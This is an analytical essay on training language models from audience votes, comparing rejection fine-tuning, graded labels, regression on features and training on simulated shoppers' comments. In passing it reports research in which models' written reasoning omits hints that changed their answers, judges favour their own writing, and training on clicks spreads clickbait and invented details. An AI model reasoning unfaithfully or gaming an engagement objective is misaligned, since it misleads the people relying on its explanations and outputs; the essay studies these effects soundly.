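A winning pitch contains many features that had nothing to do with its victory, and those the loser shares are unlikely to have decided the vote. Suppose both pitches mention the guarantee, but only the losing pitch, B, has the line about adventure. If a method raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, its two effects on the guarantee would largely cancel, and it would mainly make the adventure line less probable. RFT trains only on the winner, so it makes the guarantee more probable and has no direct effect on the adventure line.

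Over many anchors, RFT's mistakes about irrelevant features tend to average out, but using the losers makes this happen faster. Suppose 30% of all pitches mention free delivery, and shoppers don't care. Among 1,024 winners, the proportion will typically miss 30% by about 1.4 percentage points through chance alone, and RFT will train the model towards whatever proportion comes up. Half the difference between the winners' proportion and the losers' typically misses zero by only about 1.0 points. If free delivery did matter a little, both calculations would show the same average effect. The losers are therefore worth about as much here as doubling the number of anchors. (The calculation applies to the first update and to features with only a small effect on votes.)

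The experimental evidence is mixed on whether training should include the worse responses. Gui and colleagues found that using the worst of eight responses as well as the best made a large difference, but Xiong and colleagues' RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO without training on any wrong answers.

In both experiments, the rejected output was usually much worse than the preferred one, because it was either the worst of eight responses or a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. But a sales pitch that loses a vote 11–9 may be almost as good as the winner, and training the model to avoid it as strongly as one that lost 20–0 could do harm. How useful a losing pitch is for training therefore depends partly on whether the vote margin is kept too.

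### When binary labels do better

If a binary label is too coarse, developers can collect graded (ordinal) labels, such as "slightly better" and "much better". But they don't always use the grades they collect. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta's annotators used four grades of preference for Llama 3. Meta then treated the top two as the same and discarded the comparisons with the lower two.

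Discarding grades can be the right decision. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) compare two ways of finding the better of two items. One adds up graded scores, with +2 for "A is much better", +1 for "A is slightly better", and −1 and −2 for the reverse. The other counts only wins. They prove that, under certain conditions and with enough comparisons, counting wins picks the wrong item less often. They extend the result to rankings of many items.

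The reason is noise. Let $d$ be the probability that a shopper prefers A minus the probability that she prefers B, and let $X$ be the size of the grade, here 1 or 2. The signal-to-noise ratio is the square of a score's average divided by its variance. For the two methods it is

$$\text{wins only: } \frac{d^2}{1-d^2} \qquad\qquad \text{graded: } \frac{d^2}{\mathbb{E}[X^2]/\mathbb{E}[X]^2 - d^2}$$

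The fraction $\mathbb{E}[X^2]/\mathbb{E}[X]^2$ is 1 if everyone always uses the same grade and above 1 otherwise, so varying grades always lower the ratio. If shoppers answer "slightly" two thirds of the time and "much" one third, the fraction is 1.125. For two pitches of nearly equal appeal, the graded method then needs about 12.5% more shoppers to be equally reliable. This is the largest increase possible with two grades. With five, the increase can reach about 56%, even if stronger grades are never more common than weaker ones.

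The result holds only if the method adds up scores, nobody can declare a tie, and there are enough comparisons. The strictest condition comes from the formula Xu and colleagues use for the grades. In that formula, the gap between two items affects which one a person prefers, but once the winner is known, it has no effect on the size of the grade. A shopper would be just as likely to answer "much better" when comparing two almost identical pitches as when comparing a good pitch with gibberish. Under this assumption, the grades contain no information about the gap beyond the direction of the choice, so using them can only add noise.

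Honest grades probably depend on the gap. But some people answer "much better" to everything, and if such habits explain most of the variation in grades, assuming that grades don't depend on the gap is a reasonable approximation.

Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. For each pair of popular films, they took 70% of the users who had given the two films different ratings and tried to predict which film the remaining users preferred. Counting how many users rated each film higher predicted this better than adding up the rating differences, and the improvement was highly statistically significant. The test favors counting, though, because it scores only which film each remaining user preferred, not by how much. If most users slightly prefer one film and a minority hate it, counting gives the right answer on this test, but the rating differences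 may better indicate which film people value more on average.

Liu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from a different assumption. They assume that a label is a number between 0 and 1 whose average equals the share of the population that prefers response A. Suppose that share is 80%. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. A label that can also be 0.5 has the same average if it is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, but its variance is 0.06. They prove that the finer label's lower variance gives a better guarantee on how well a reward model will perform on new data. The proof also requires the training loss to be linear in the label, as the usual losses are.

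One proposal for getting labels like these from people is to tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. It is doubtful whether annotators can estimate that percentage.

Their experiments didn't test it, because they simulated all the labels with a large reward model, in a way that satisfied the assumption. They then trained two small reward models on labels of varying fineness. This is how often each model picked the better response on a separate benchmark:

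| Labels | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| 3 levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 5 levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a single middle option. On held-out data from the training collection, the differences were below one percentage point.

The two theories are compatible. Grades add noise if their size is unrelated to the real difference between the responses, and reduce noise if they bring each label closer to the population's preference. Which of these holds for a particular audience is an empirical question, and neither paper answers it for shoppers reading sales pitches.

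El and Zou could avoid the question by using vote shares, which don't require grading. If the twenty shoppers are a fair sample of the audience, their vote share will on average equal the audience's. The majority label lacks this property. It is good at identifying the more popular pitch, but it is a poor measure of how much more popular that pitch is. The vote share would measure this, and El and Zou already have to count the votes to find the winner.

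## Whether many labels together reveal the reasons

The limit of about one bit applies to a single anchor, and a shop has many anchors. Market researchers often learn what buyers value from their choices alone. They show people pairs of watches that differ in price, weight and battery life, and ask only which one each person would buy. One choice doesn't show why the person made it, but from a few thousand the researchers can estimate how much an extra day of battery life is worth to buyers. Votes on sales pitches might work the same way. If pitches that mention the guarantee keep winning whatever else they contain, the guarantee is probably one of the reasons.

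### A regression on two features

Take two features of a pitch, vividness and an invented detail. Let $x_v$ be 1 if only pitch A is vivid, −1 if only pitch B is, and 0 if both or neither are. Define $x_d$ in the same way for invented details. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes a logistic regression:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_v x_v + \beta_d x_d)}}$$

The coefficients $\beta_v$ and $\beta_d$ are the amounts each feature adds to a pitch's hidden score. Fitting the regression finds the values that make the recorded labels most probable.

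Here are four hypothetical audiences. The percentages show how often a pitch with the feature beats a pitch without it:

| $\beta_v$ | $\beta_d$ | Only vividness differs | Only the invented detail differs | One pitch has both, the other neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 69% | 50% | 69% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 50% | 69% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| 1.2 | −0.4 | 77% | 40% | 69% |

The last audience dislikes invented details and the second likes nothing else, but they vote identically when the two features always occur together.

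Suppose half of all pitches are vivid and half contain an invented detail, independently. With 1,024 labels from the third audience, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.09, so an estimate near 0.4 is clearly above zero. We can therefore separate the two effects using the labels, without asking anyone for a reason.

Now suppose the features go together in 99 pitches out of 100. Only about 20 of the 1,024 pairs contain a pitch with one feature and not the other, and the separate estimates depend almost entirely on those 20. The standard error rises to about 0.45, which is larger than the effect. Matching the earlier precision would take 25 times as many labels. If the features go together in every pitch, no number of labels is enough to separate their effects. The regression can still estimate the sum of the two coefficients, but any split of that sum fits equally well.

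Votes also can't reveal a preference about a feature that never differs within a pair. If the model mentions the guarantee in every pitch, votes can't show whether shoppers care about it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues call the features that do differ a dataset's "measurable preferences". In the datasets they studied, independent sampling at a high temperature mostly produced differences in style, tone and willingness to answer, while asking one model for deliberately diverse answers produced more differences in content. El and Zou drew both pitches from the same model with the same prompt, so their votes probably reveal more about style than about which facts to include.

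Real texts also have far more than two features. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) represent each option by 4,096 numbers from a language model. With one coefficient per number, 1,024 choices leave at least 3,072 independent ways to change the coefficients without affecting the fit. They give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes first in the alphabet, but nothing in a standard Bradley–Terry model favours either explanation.

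### What RFT does with the votes

RFT doesn't fit a regression. By the covariance result, it copies whatever is commoner among the winners than among the candidates in general.

This works quite well for features that have nothing to do with winning. With a hundred times as many anchors, the typical chance movement in the free-delivery example would shrink from 1.4 percentage points to 0.14. So the information argument is too strong if it implies that RFT can't separate useful features from useless ones.

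More data doesn't help RFT with confounded features, which correlate with winning because they appear alongside something else that wins. In one version of the three-pitch example, the invented detail lost votes, yet its share of the output still rose from 10% to 10.5% because only vivid pitches contained it. A hundred times as many anchors would only make this rise more certain. With enough of those same votes, a regression would give vividness a coefficient of about 0.41 and the invented detail about −0.15. The labels therefore contain the information that inventing details loses votes, but RFT doesn't use it.

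El and Zou's design removes one kind of confounding. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) warns that outside factors such as time trends can influence both what a company writes and how people respond. For instance, a shop that writes its vivid pitches in December might attribute its extra Christmas sales to vividness. El and Zou avoid this problem by showing the same shoppers two pitches for the same product, but their design can't separate the effects of features that occur together in a pitch.

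### Evidence from headline tests

Upworthy's archive of headline experiments shows how much a model can learn from pooled choices. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) asked an eight-billion-parameter model which of two headlines readers would click. It was right for 53.7% of 2,892 pairs, barely better than guessing. After fine-tuning on the click records of earlier tests, it was right for 86.5%. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model without this training, was right for 72.1%. The pairs all had a statistically clear winner, so a random pair of headlines would be harder.

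This strongly supports the idea that many labels together contain information that no single label does. It also shows why a language model's guesses about an audience need checking. In the real tests, headlines with a question mark tended to lose to headlines without one (a correlation of −0.174). The untrained model favoured question marks. Opus got the direction of the effect right but underestimated its size by more than half. A version of the smaller model trained on clicks came close, at −0.165.

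Even so, Jung and An caution that these correlations show what each predictor relies on, not why readers clicked. In one of their pairs, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click rate of 1.20%, while "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" had 0.27%. The losing headline has a question mark, but it also names the superhero, which leaves readers less to be curious about. Upworthy randomly assigned readers to whole headlines, so the difference in click rate can be attributed to the choice of headline, but not specifically to the question mark, which Upworthy didn't vary separately.

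Banerjee and Urminsky make a similar complaint about headline testing in general. The tests identify the best headline for a particular article, but little is known about which features of a headline would work elsewhere.

K. Sudhir of Yale and his colleagues are trying to extract more general lessons from the same archive. They start from a failure of training on outcomes alone. According to *From What Works to Why It Works*, ordinary fine-tuning on the test results raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common. The training method was DPO, which uses losing headlines as well as winning ones, so including the losing headlines doesn't prevent this. Perhaps "shocking" did win some clicks, but readers would soon stop responding to it if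 a site used it in nearly half of its headlines.

The remedy in *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025) is to give the model explicit hypotheses about what attracts readers. A language model looks at small batches of winning and losing headlines and proposes explanations, such as a curiosity gap or a story with a clear protagonist. The researchers test how each explanation affects the quality of generated headlines across the training data, then search for the best combination to guide fine-tuning. Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time and those from standard fine-tuning 31.5% of the time. The output also contained less clickbait and hyperbole, although the method did not target either.

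Testing the first guesses is important because they may explain differences that arose by chance. Sudhir illustrates the data with two headlines about the death penalty, one with 19 clicks from 3,017 views and the other with 26 from 2,974. He describes this as a 38% higher click rate that comes from framing. But if readers were equally likely to click either headline, a gap at least this large would appear about 27% of the time. A language model asked why the second headline did better could easily produce a convincing explanation even if the difference was luck.

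Testing a hypothesis on the whole dataset removes many such explanations. It is also a kind of intervention, but on the writing model rather than on readers, because the researchers change the guidance and measure how the headlines change. "Readers click because of a curiosity gap" could be false and still be useful guidance, for example if it steers the model away from the word "shocking". Testing the claim about readers would require showing them headlines that differ only in whether they have a curiosity gap.

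### Reasons inferred by a language model

Other methods start from preference labels and try to recover a list of reasons. Before *Moloch's Bargain*, Zou worked on one of them in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025). The researchers kept 18,319 English comparisons with a single question and a clear winner from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. For each comparison, they told GPT-4o which answer the user had preferred and asked it for the likely reasons.

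This gave 4,469 differently worded preferences. GPT-4o grouped them into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of the comparisons. Clarity was the most common, at 48% of comparisons, followed by thoroughness at 39% and accuracy at 29%. The 21 categories cover more than 89% of the 4,469 preferences. The paper's abstract describes this as 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals, which is a much stronger claim than a count of GPT-4o's phrases can support.

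To validate the reasons, 50 recruits each reviewed 20 comparisons. They saw which answer the original voter had preferred and chose an explanation from GPT-4o's reason, four reasons drawn from other comparisons in the dataset, and "other". They picked GPT-4o's reason over 70% of the time and "other" 8.35% of the time. The original voters never took part, so the recruits were guessing, as GPT-4o had. The four reasons from other comparisons may not have fitted the answers at all. If the winning answer was short, "concise" would look like a good explanation even if the voter had chosen that answer for its accuracy.

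Vodrahalli and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the comparisons in each category, and nearly 40% of the preferences showed a significant improvement. Training on the "concise" category made answers 60% shorter. This confirms that GPT-4o sorted the comparisons sensibly, but it doesn't show why people voted as they did, because training on pairs in which the shorter answer won will shorten a model's answers whatever the voters' reasons were.

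In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used inferred reasons during training to limit drift over repeated rounds. They took 10,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and had GPT-4o infer which features had decided each label. GPT-4o chose from a fixed list of five dimensions with five features each. Under style, for example, the features were clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. It had to choose one feature in every dimension, so each label received five reasons even if a single feature had decided it.

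A classifier then learned to assign features to new prompts, and the researchers adjusted its output so that each feature stayed as common as in the original data. They turned the assigned features into written instructions for the model. After four rounds of training, these were the win rates against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that uses GPT-4 as the judge and corrects for length:

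| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 13.13% |
| SPA, the method they built on | 14.23% |
| With randomly assigned features | 11.58% |
| With the classifier's features, unadjusted | 12.52% |
| With the classifier's features, adjusted | 15.24% |

The complete method also kept the mix of features much closer to where it started. The comparison with random features shows that the inferred features contain something worth training on. But most of the improvement came from the adjustment, and none of these results depends on GPT-4o having identified the real reasons. If GPT-4o had swapped the labels "vivid" and "clear" throughout, keeping the mix constant might still have prevented the drift.

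In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), a language model proposes general principles that might explain a set of choices. The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and checks how well a language model following them can reproduce the original labels. This check would eliminate a principle that sounds good but doesn't predict the labels. It couldn't separate two features that always occur together. If the vivid pitch were always the one with the surprising detail, "choose the vivid pitch" and "choose the pitch with the surprising detail" would reproduce the same labels.

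Movva and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, rather than a language model, to find features. This small network compresses the difference between two responses into a few active features out of 32. A language model then describes each feature from examples, and a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to winning, with response length held constant. Across seven datasets, the features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

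They also compared the features with explanations that some annotators had written for their choices. In 60.4% of 5,000 comparisons, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for sets of randomly chosen inactive features. This is better evidence than outsiders' guesses. However, a match only requires the explanation to mention a difference between the two responses, and people often misjudge their own reasons.

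One of their results illustrates a confounded feature. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment seems an unlikely reason. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions. The annotators were probably rejecting answers that went off topic, but a model trained on these labels could learn to avoid sustainability even when somebody asks about it.

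Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not cause people's choices, but say that a model can still learn them. They showed this with comparisons in which people had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. Reversing the labels on 1,000 of these raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%). The experiment intervened on the labels, so it measures what a model learns from them, not why people voted as they did.

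Correlations may be enough for a shop that only wants to predict what RFT will do. It needs to know why buyers prefer some outputs only if it wants to keep what they like and remove the rest.

Reward models can use similar features directly. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) has GPT-4o describe each feature and classifies it as positive or negative by its correlation with human preferences, which again doesn't show whether the feature caused those preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consult the person who made the choice. A language model lists possible reasons and condenses them into about ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. After each choice, people see what the system has inferred about them and can correct it. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, using the named dimensions improved predictions of new choices,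 and the corrections could improve them further.

### Changing one feature at a time

The direct way to test whether shoppers like an invented battery life is to replace it with something true and let them choose between the two versions of the pitch. The replacement should be about as long and vivid as the original. Deleting the sentence would also shorten the pitch, so shoppers might choose based on length.

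When vividness and invention went together in 99 pitches out of 100, separating their effects took over 25,000 labels. About 500 pairs that differ only in the invented detail would estimate its effect as precisely. With twenty shoppers voting on each pair, that is 10,000 votes, roughly half as many as El and Zou collected for each training set. The result would apply to the kinds of pitch tested. An invented battery life might help a dull pitch more than one that already has a good selling point, so the shop should start from a varied set of pitches.

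Researchers can also ask people which features they prefer, without writing new examples. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, someone choosing mushrooms can say which colour or shape they prefer as well as which mushroom. People can easily do this for colour, but a shopper can't say whether she prefers invented details if she doesn't know which details are invented.

RFT could use single-feature pairs without any regression. Suppose the two candidates for each product are equally vivid and differ only in whether they contain an invented detail, and shoppers choose the one without it 55% of the time. The detail then appears in 50% of the candidates but only 45% of the winners, so training makes it less common. With ordinary pairs, training made it more common even though shoppers disliked inventions just as much. If shoppers like the invented detail, single-feature pairs will make RFT spread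 it faster.

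## Training on the reasons the audience gives

Testing one feature at a time requires new pitches and new votes. El and Zou already had another possible source of reasons, because each simulated shopper writes down thoughts about the two pitches before choosing one. Their second method, text feedback (TFB), trains the model to predict these thoughts. They hoped this would help the model learn in more detail which parts of a pitch work.

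### The added prediction task

TFB keeps the RFT loss and adds a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TFB}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \pi_\theta\big(t_i^{(j)} \,\big|\, a^{(j)}, m_1^{(j)}, \dots, m_n^{(j)}\big)$$

Here $t_i$ is what shopper $i$ wrote, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. El and Zou used $\lambda = 1$ with twenty shoppers and two candidate responses. With $\lambda = 0$, TFB would be ordinary RFT.

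For each anchor, the model still learns to write the winning response from the product description alone. It now also learns to write what the twenty shoppers thought, given the description and both pitches. The printed prompt for this second task describes the model as an online shopper who has come across two sales pitches and will eventually choose one. The text to predict is one shopper's thoughts.

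TFB contains no grades, although El and Zou describe it as based on process rewards, which are grades for individual steps of a response, such as lines of a mathematical solution. Suppose a shopper writes that the guarantee is reassuring and the line about adventure is silly. Training makes the model better at predicting this comment, but nothing in the loss makes the adventure line less probable. Training gives the same weight to a comment that criticizes the winning pitch as to one that praises it.

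The new term affects the pitches only indirectly. The prompt for writing a pitch contains the description, while the prompt for predicting a comment contains the description and two finished pitches. If a model stored a separate list of probabilities for every prompt, training on comments would change only the lists for comment prompts, and TFB and RFT would produce the same pitches. A real model uses the same parameters for both tasks, so learning that shoppers find guarantees reassuring may make it mention guarantees more often, but the loss doesn't ensure this.

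The comments also make up most of the training text. In the earlier example, a winning response had 300 tokens of thinking and 100 tokens of pitch. If each shopper writes 100 tokens, the twenty comments add 2,000, and the pitch is about 4% of the total. If each comment is a separate training example, as the printed prompt suggests, each anchor yields 21 examples. At the same batch size, one epoch takes 1,344 updates, compared with 64 for RFT. Any advantage of TFB over RFT could come partly from the extra training.

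### Comments without a commenter

What a shopper writes depends on the character that gpt-4o-mini is playing, but neither the loss nor the printed prompt identifies the character. The prompt contains the words "Considering your character" and then describes no character. The best the model can do is to learn the average of the shoppers' distributions:

$$\pi_\theta(t \mid a, m_1, m_2) \approx \frac{1}{20}\sum_{x=1}^{20} P_x(t \mid m_1, m_2)$$

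$P_x(t \mid m_1, m_2)$ is the probability that character $x$ writes $t$ about the two pitches. If the same twenty characters comment on every product, about 5% of the model's comments should be ones Dorothy might write, and another 5% should be ones the *Galaxy Quest* actor might write.

Leaving out the character makes each comment harder to predict by at most $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits, which is probably small compared with the information in a whole paragraph. It also matches the main task, where the model isn't told who will read its pitch. However, the model can't learn directly that one group of shoppers wants a guarantee and another wants a heart-rate monitor, because it has to infer the groups from how the comments are written.

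A second mismatch is that the model sees the product description when it predicts the shoppers' thoughts, but the shoppers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't point out in their comments that a claim is missing from the description.

### How much TFB gained

These are TFB's excess win rates in percentage points, first against the baseline and then against RFT. A negative number means TFB lost.

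| Model and audience | Sales: baseline | Sales: RFT | Elections: baseline | Elections: RFT | Social media: baseline | Social media: RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographic | +0.52 | −0.10 | +3.04 | +0.68 | +7.51 | +3.60 |
| Llama, biographic | +5.93 | +0.48 | +4.87 | +1.64 | +2.43 | −0.51 |
| Qwen, demographic | +7.75 | +3.31 | +4.90 | +1.08 | +5.70 | +4.16 |
| Llama, demographic | +7.09 | −0.39 | +7.10 | +1.27 | +5.83 | +0.28 |

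TFB beat the baseline in all twelve cases. With the biographic audience, its average advantage over RFT was 0.19 points on sales, 1.16 on elections and 1.55 on social media. With the demographic audience, the averages were 1.46, 1.18 and 2.22.

El and Zou conclude that TFB gives stronger and more consistent gains than RFT on average, but the evidence is fairly weak. TFB lost to RFT in three of the twelve comparisons, by at most about half a point. Only three of its wins, all with Qwen, exceed the sampling margin of about 3.1 points. Qwen gained an average of 2.1 points from the comments, and Llama gained only 0.5.

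TFB's average advantage over all twelve comparisons is 1.3 points. If the comparisons were independent, the margin of error on this average would be about 0.9 points, so TFB probably has a small advantage in this simulation. But the comparisons within a task share evaluation anchors, and a second training run might give different results. The human participants who preferred Llama's TFB pitches were comparing them with the baseline's pitches, so their choices don't show whether the comments helped.

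### When the writer is also the audience

El and Zou also tried TFB with gpt-4o-mini as both writer and audience, which gives four more comparisons:

| Task and audience | TFB against baseline | TFB against RFT |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, biographic | +6.38 | −1.91 |
| Social media, biographic | −1.00 | −2.38 |
| Sales, demographic | +5.24 | +0.52 |
| Social media, demographic | +2.07 | −0.47 |

TFB did worse than RFT in three of them, and in one it did worse than the model with no training. Every gap between TFB and RFT is within the margin of error, so the results are too weak to show that the comments did harm, but the advantage they gave Qwen does not appear here.

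This makes sense because gpt-4o-mini wrote the comments itself. The average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over a model's own output is zero, which is also why the winners' and losers' gradients cancelled in the comparison of RFT with REINFORCE. If gpt-4o-mini had learned to predict its comments from exactly the prompts it wrote them for, the new term would have had no average effect at the start of training. But the two prompts differ in the character and the product description, so the model had something left to learn, though much less than Qwen or Llama did.

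The test is therefore evidence against one simple explanation of TFB, that a model writes better pitches once it has practised explaining the reasons for a choice. That practice should have helped gpt-4o-mini too. It seems more likely that Qwen learned something from gpt-4o-mini that it didn't already have.

### Reasons, knowledge or style

That something could be the reasons for particular votes, as El and Zou intended. It could be general knowledge, for example that people who buy refurbished electronics worry about the battery. El and Zou consider this promising, because it would mean that models can absorb new knowledge from feedback. But they also suggest that the trained model may pick up gpt-4o-mini's style, and that the simulated shoppers may then prefer its pitches because they sound familiar. They cite Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who found that language models used as judges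 recognise and favour their own writing.

The gpt-4o-mini test can't separate these explanations, because a model that writes the comments already has the reasons, the knowledge and the style. The comments might also help in a fourth way, by showing the margin of the vote. If twelve shoppers praise pitch A and eight praise pitch B, the majority label records only that A won.

A better experiment would keep the number and length of the texts fixed and change what is in them:

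| Text the model learns to predict | Reasons for this vote | General knowledge | gpt-4o-mini's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original thoughts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same thoughts, reworded by another model | Yes | Yes | Mostly removed |
| Thoughts about other pairs of pitches | No | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-4o-mini's comments on unrelated subjects | No | No | Yes |

If thoughts about other pairs worked as well as the original ones, the reasons for individual votes would add nothing. If the reworded thoughts worked much worse, style would be the most likely explanation. A fifth version could train the model to predict each shopper's choice, A or B, to measure how much of the gain comes from the vote margin. People, or at least an unrelated language model, should also judge the results, since a pitch that wins by sounding like gpt-4o-mini should lose most of its advantage with those judges.

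One research group has already run shuffled comments as a control, although on a very different task. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, had a language model propose molecules that might bind to a given protein. In each round, an evaluator compared the new molecule with the best one so far and returned a verdict with written feedback. The language model read all the earlier feedback before its next attempt, and its parameters never changed. These are average scores over six proteins, where higher is better:

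| Feedback | Score |
|---|---|
| Verdict and written feedback | 9.908 |
| Verdict only | 8.168 |
| None, keeping the best of many independent attempts | 8.127 |
| Written feedback shuffled between pairs of molecules | 7.805 |

The verdict alone was hardly better than no feedback, and feedback about the wrong molecules was worse than none, so the content of the comments clearly mattered. One protein accounts for a large part of the gap between the first two rows, but full feedback did better for all six proteins, and the average gap without that protein is still 1.1 points.

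This is the clearest controlled comparison between written feedback and a binary signal, but it probably overstates how much a shopper's comment could help. The written feedback included computed chemical properties and comparisons with known compounds. These are measurements of the molecule, and they would be useful whatever the evaluator's reasons for preferring it.

### Whether stated reasons are real

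A shopper may give a reason that had nothing to do with her choice. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 people looked at a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the pair they thought was best. 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When the experimenters asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had played a part.

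Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using common theories about why people act as they do. Such an explanation can still be right. If guarantees usually do persuade buyers, a buyer who says the guarantee persuaded her is probably correct, even if she has no special insight into her own decision and an onlooker could have made the same guess.

Experiments on choice blindness go further by secretly changing the outcome of a choice. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, invited supermarket customers to taste two jams or smell two teas, choose their favourite, and then try it again and explain their choice. The researchers had swapped the contents of the containers, so customers were explaining why they preferred the one they had rejected. The customers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. People can therefore give a fluent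 explanation for a choice they never made, so fluency is poor evidence that an explanation is true. Their explanations for their real choices may still be true.

El and Zou's simulated shoppers have one advantage over the customers because they write their thoughts before deciding. When gpt-4o-mini generates the decision, it can use that text, so the thoughts may help cause the choice, which an explanation written afterwards can't do.

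Even reasoning written before an answer can leave out what influenced that answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote reasoning to support it. Of 426 explanations for answers that followed the bias, only one mentioned the pattern.

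Newer models trained to reason at length have the same problem. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) added hints about the answer to questions and measured how often a model's reasoning mentioned the hint when it had changed the model's answer. The rate was about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, and neither experiment involved shopping, but gpt-4o-mini is older still, and there is no particular reason to expect its shoppers' explanations to be more accurate.

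A simulated audience at least makes it easy to check whether a stated reason decided the choice. If eight shoppers mention the guarantee, the experimenter can replace it with another true selling point of similar length and ask the same eight to choose again. If all eight still pick the same pitch, the guarantee probably wasn't decisive. Showing the pitches in the opposite order would show whether position affects these shoppers as it affected the people choosing stockings. El and Zou describe randomising the order for their human participants but don't mention doing so for the simulated ones.

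TFB can still raise win rates if the reasons shoppers give are false. A comment that praises the guarantee may still contain useful information about what buyers like. But the original argument for TFB was that the thoughts can be used to identify which parts of a particular pitch were compelling, and that argument fails if shoppers are only giving plausible theories about why they chose as they did.

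### Putting the comment in the prompt

TFB has the model predict the comment. Another option is to put the comment in the prompt and have the model predict the response that received it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that learn from written feedback, orders them by how much of the critique they keep. Putting the comment in the prompt is at the end that keeps the most.

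Bayes' rule shows how it works. Let $c$ be a comment, $\pi_0(m \mid a)$ the probability that the baseline writes pitch $m$, and $p(c \mid a, m)$ the chance that the pitch attracts the comment. Then

$$\pi(m \mid a, c) = \frac{\pi_0(m \mid a)\, p(c \mid a, m)}{\sum_{m'} \pi_0(m' \mid a)\, p(c \mid a, m')}$$

Suppose the comment is "That's reassuring", and the model can write only the three pitches from the first toy example:

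| Pitch | Probability before | Chance of the comment | Probability given the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Looks like new." | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| "Tracks your heart rate." | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| "Comes with a guarantee." | 20% | 60% | 60% |

TFB's extra term teaches the model something like the third column. Conditioning teaches it the last column, so a shop can put the comment it wants to receive into the prompt and get a suitable pitch. With conditioning, the reason affects the writing directly, so the method doesn't rely on learning from one task to carry over to another.

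Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) used an early version of this idea in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*. They put a worse and a better response into one training text, labelling the responses "Bad" and "Good" or using short sentences to the same effect. After training, they prompted the model with "Good". They excluded the feedback words from the loss because training on them made the model's output worse, whereas TFB includes such words in the loss.

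They also tested whether sentences worked better than plain labels. Human judges preferred summaries from the model trained with sentences in 15.1% of cases and summaries from the model trained with labels in 10.6%, with ties in the remaining 74.3%. (The paper's text gives 14.1% and 11.6%.) Such a small difference is to be expected, because the researchers generated the sentences from templates and ratings, so the sentences contained hardly any information that the ratings didn't.

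A fairer test of free text comes from Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. They had one judge, GPT-5-nano, write a critique of each response and also give it a numerical score, so both kinds of feedback came from the same source. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. The figures are average accuracy on five tests:

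| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Predicting the critique | 9.1% |
| Conditioning on the critique | 28.8% |
| RFT on correct answers | 30.4% |
| Conditioning, then further rounds with new critiques | 38.7% |
| GRPO on the judge's scores | 38.4% |

Conditioning on critiques did slightly worse than RFT on a fixed dataset, and about as well as GRPO when the model kept drawing new samples. On this evidence, replacing a score with a full critique made little difference to accuracy. But scores suit mathematics better than they suit sales pitches, because a mathematical answer is either right or wrong.

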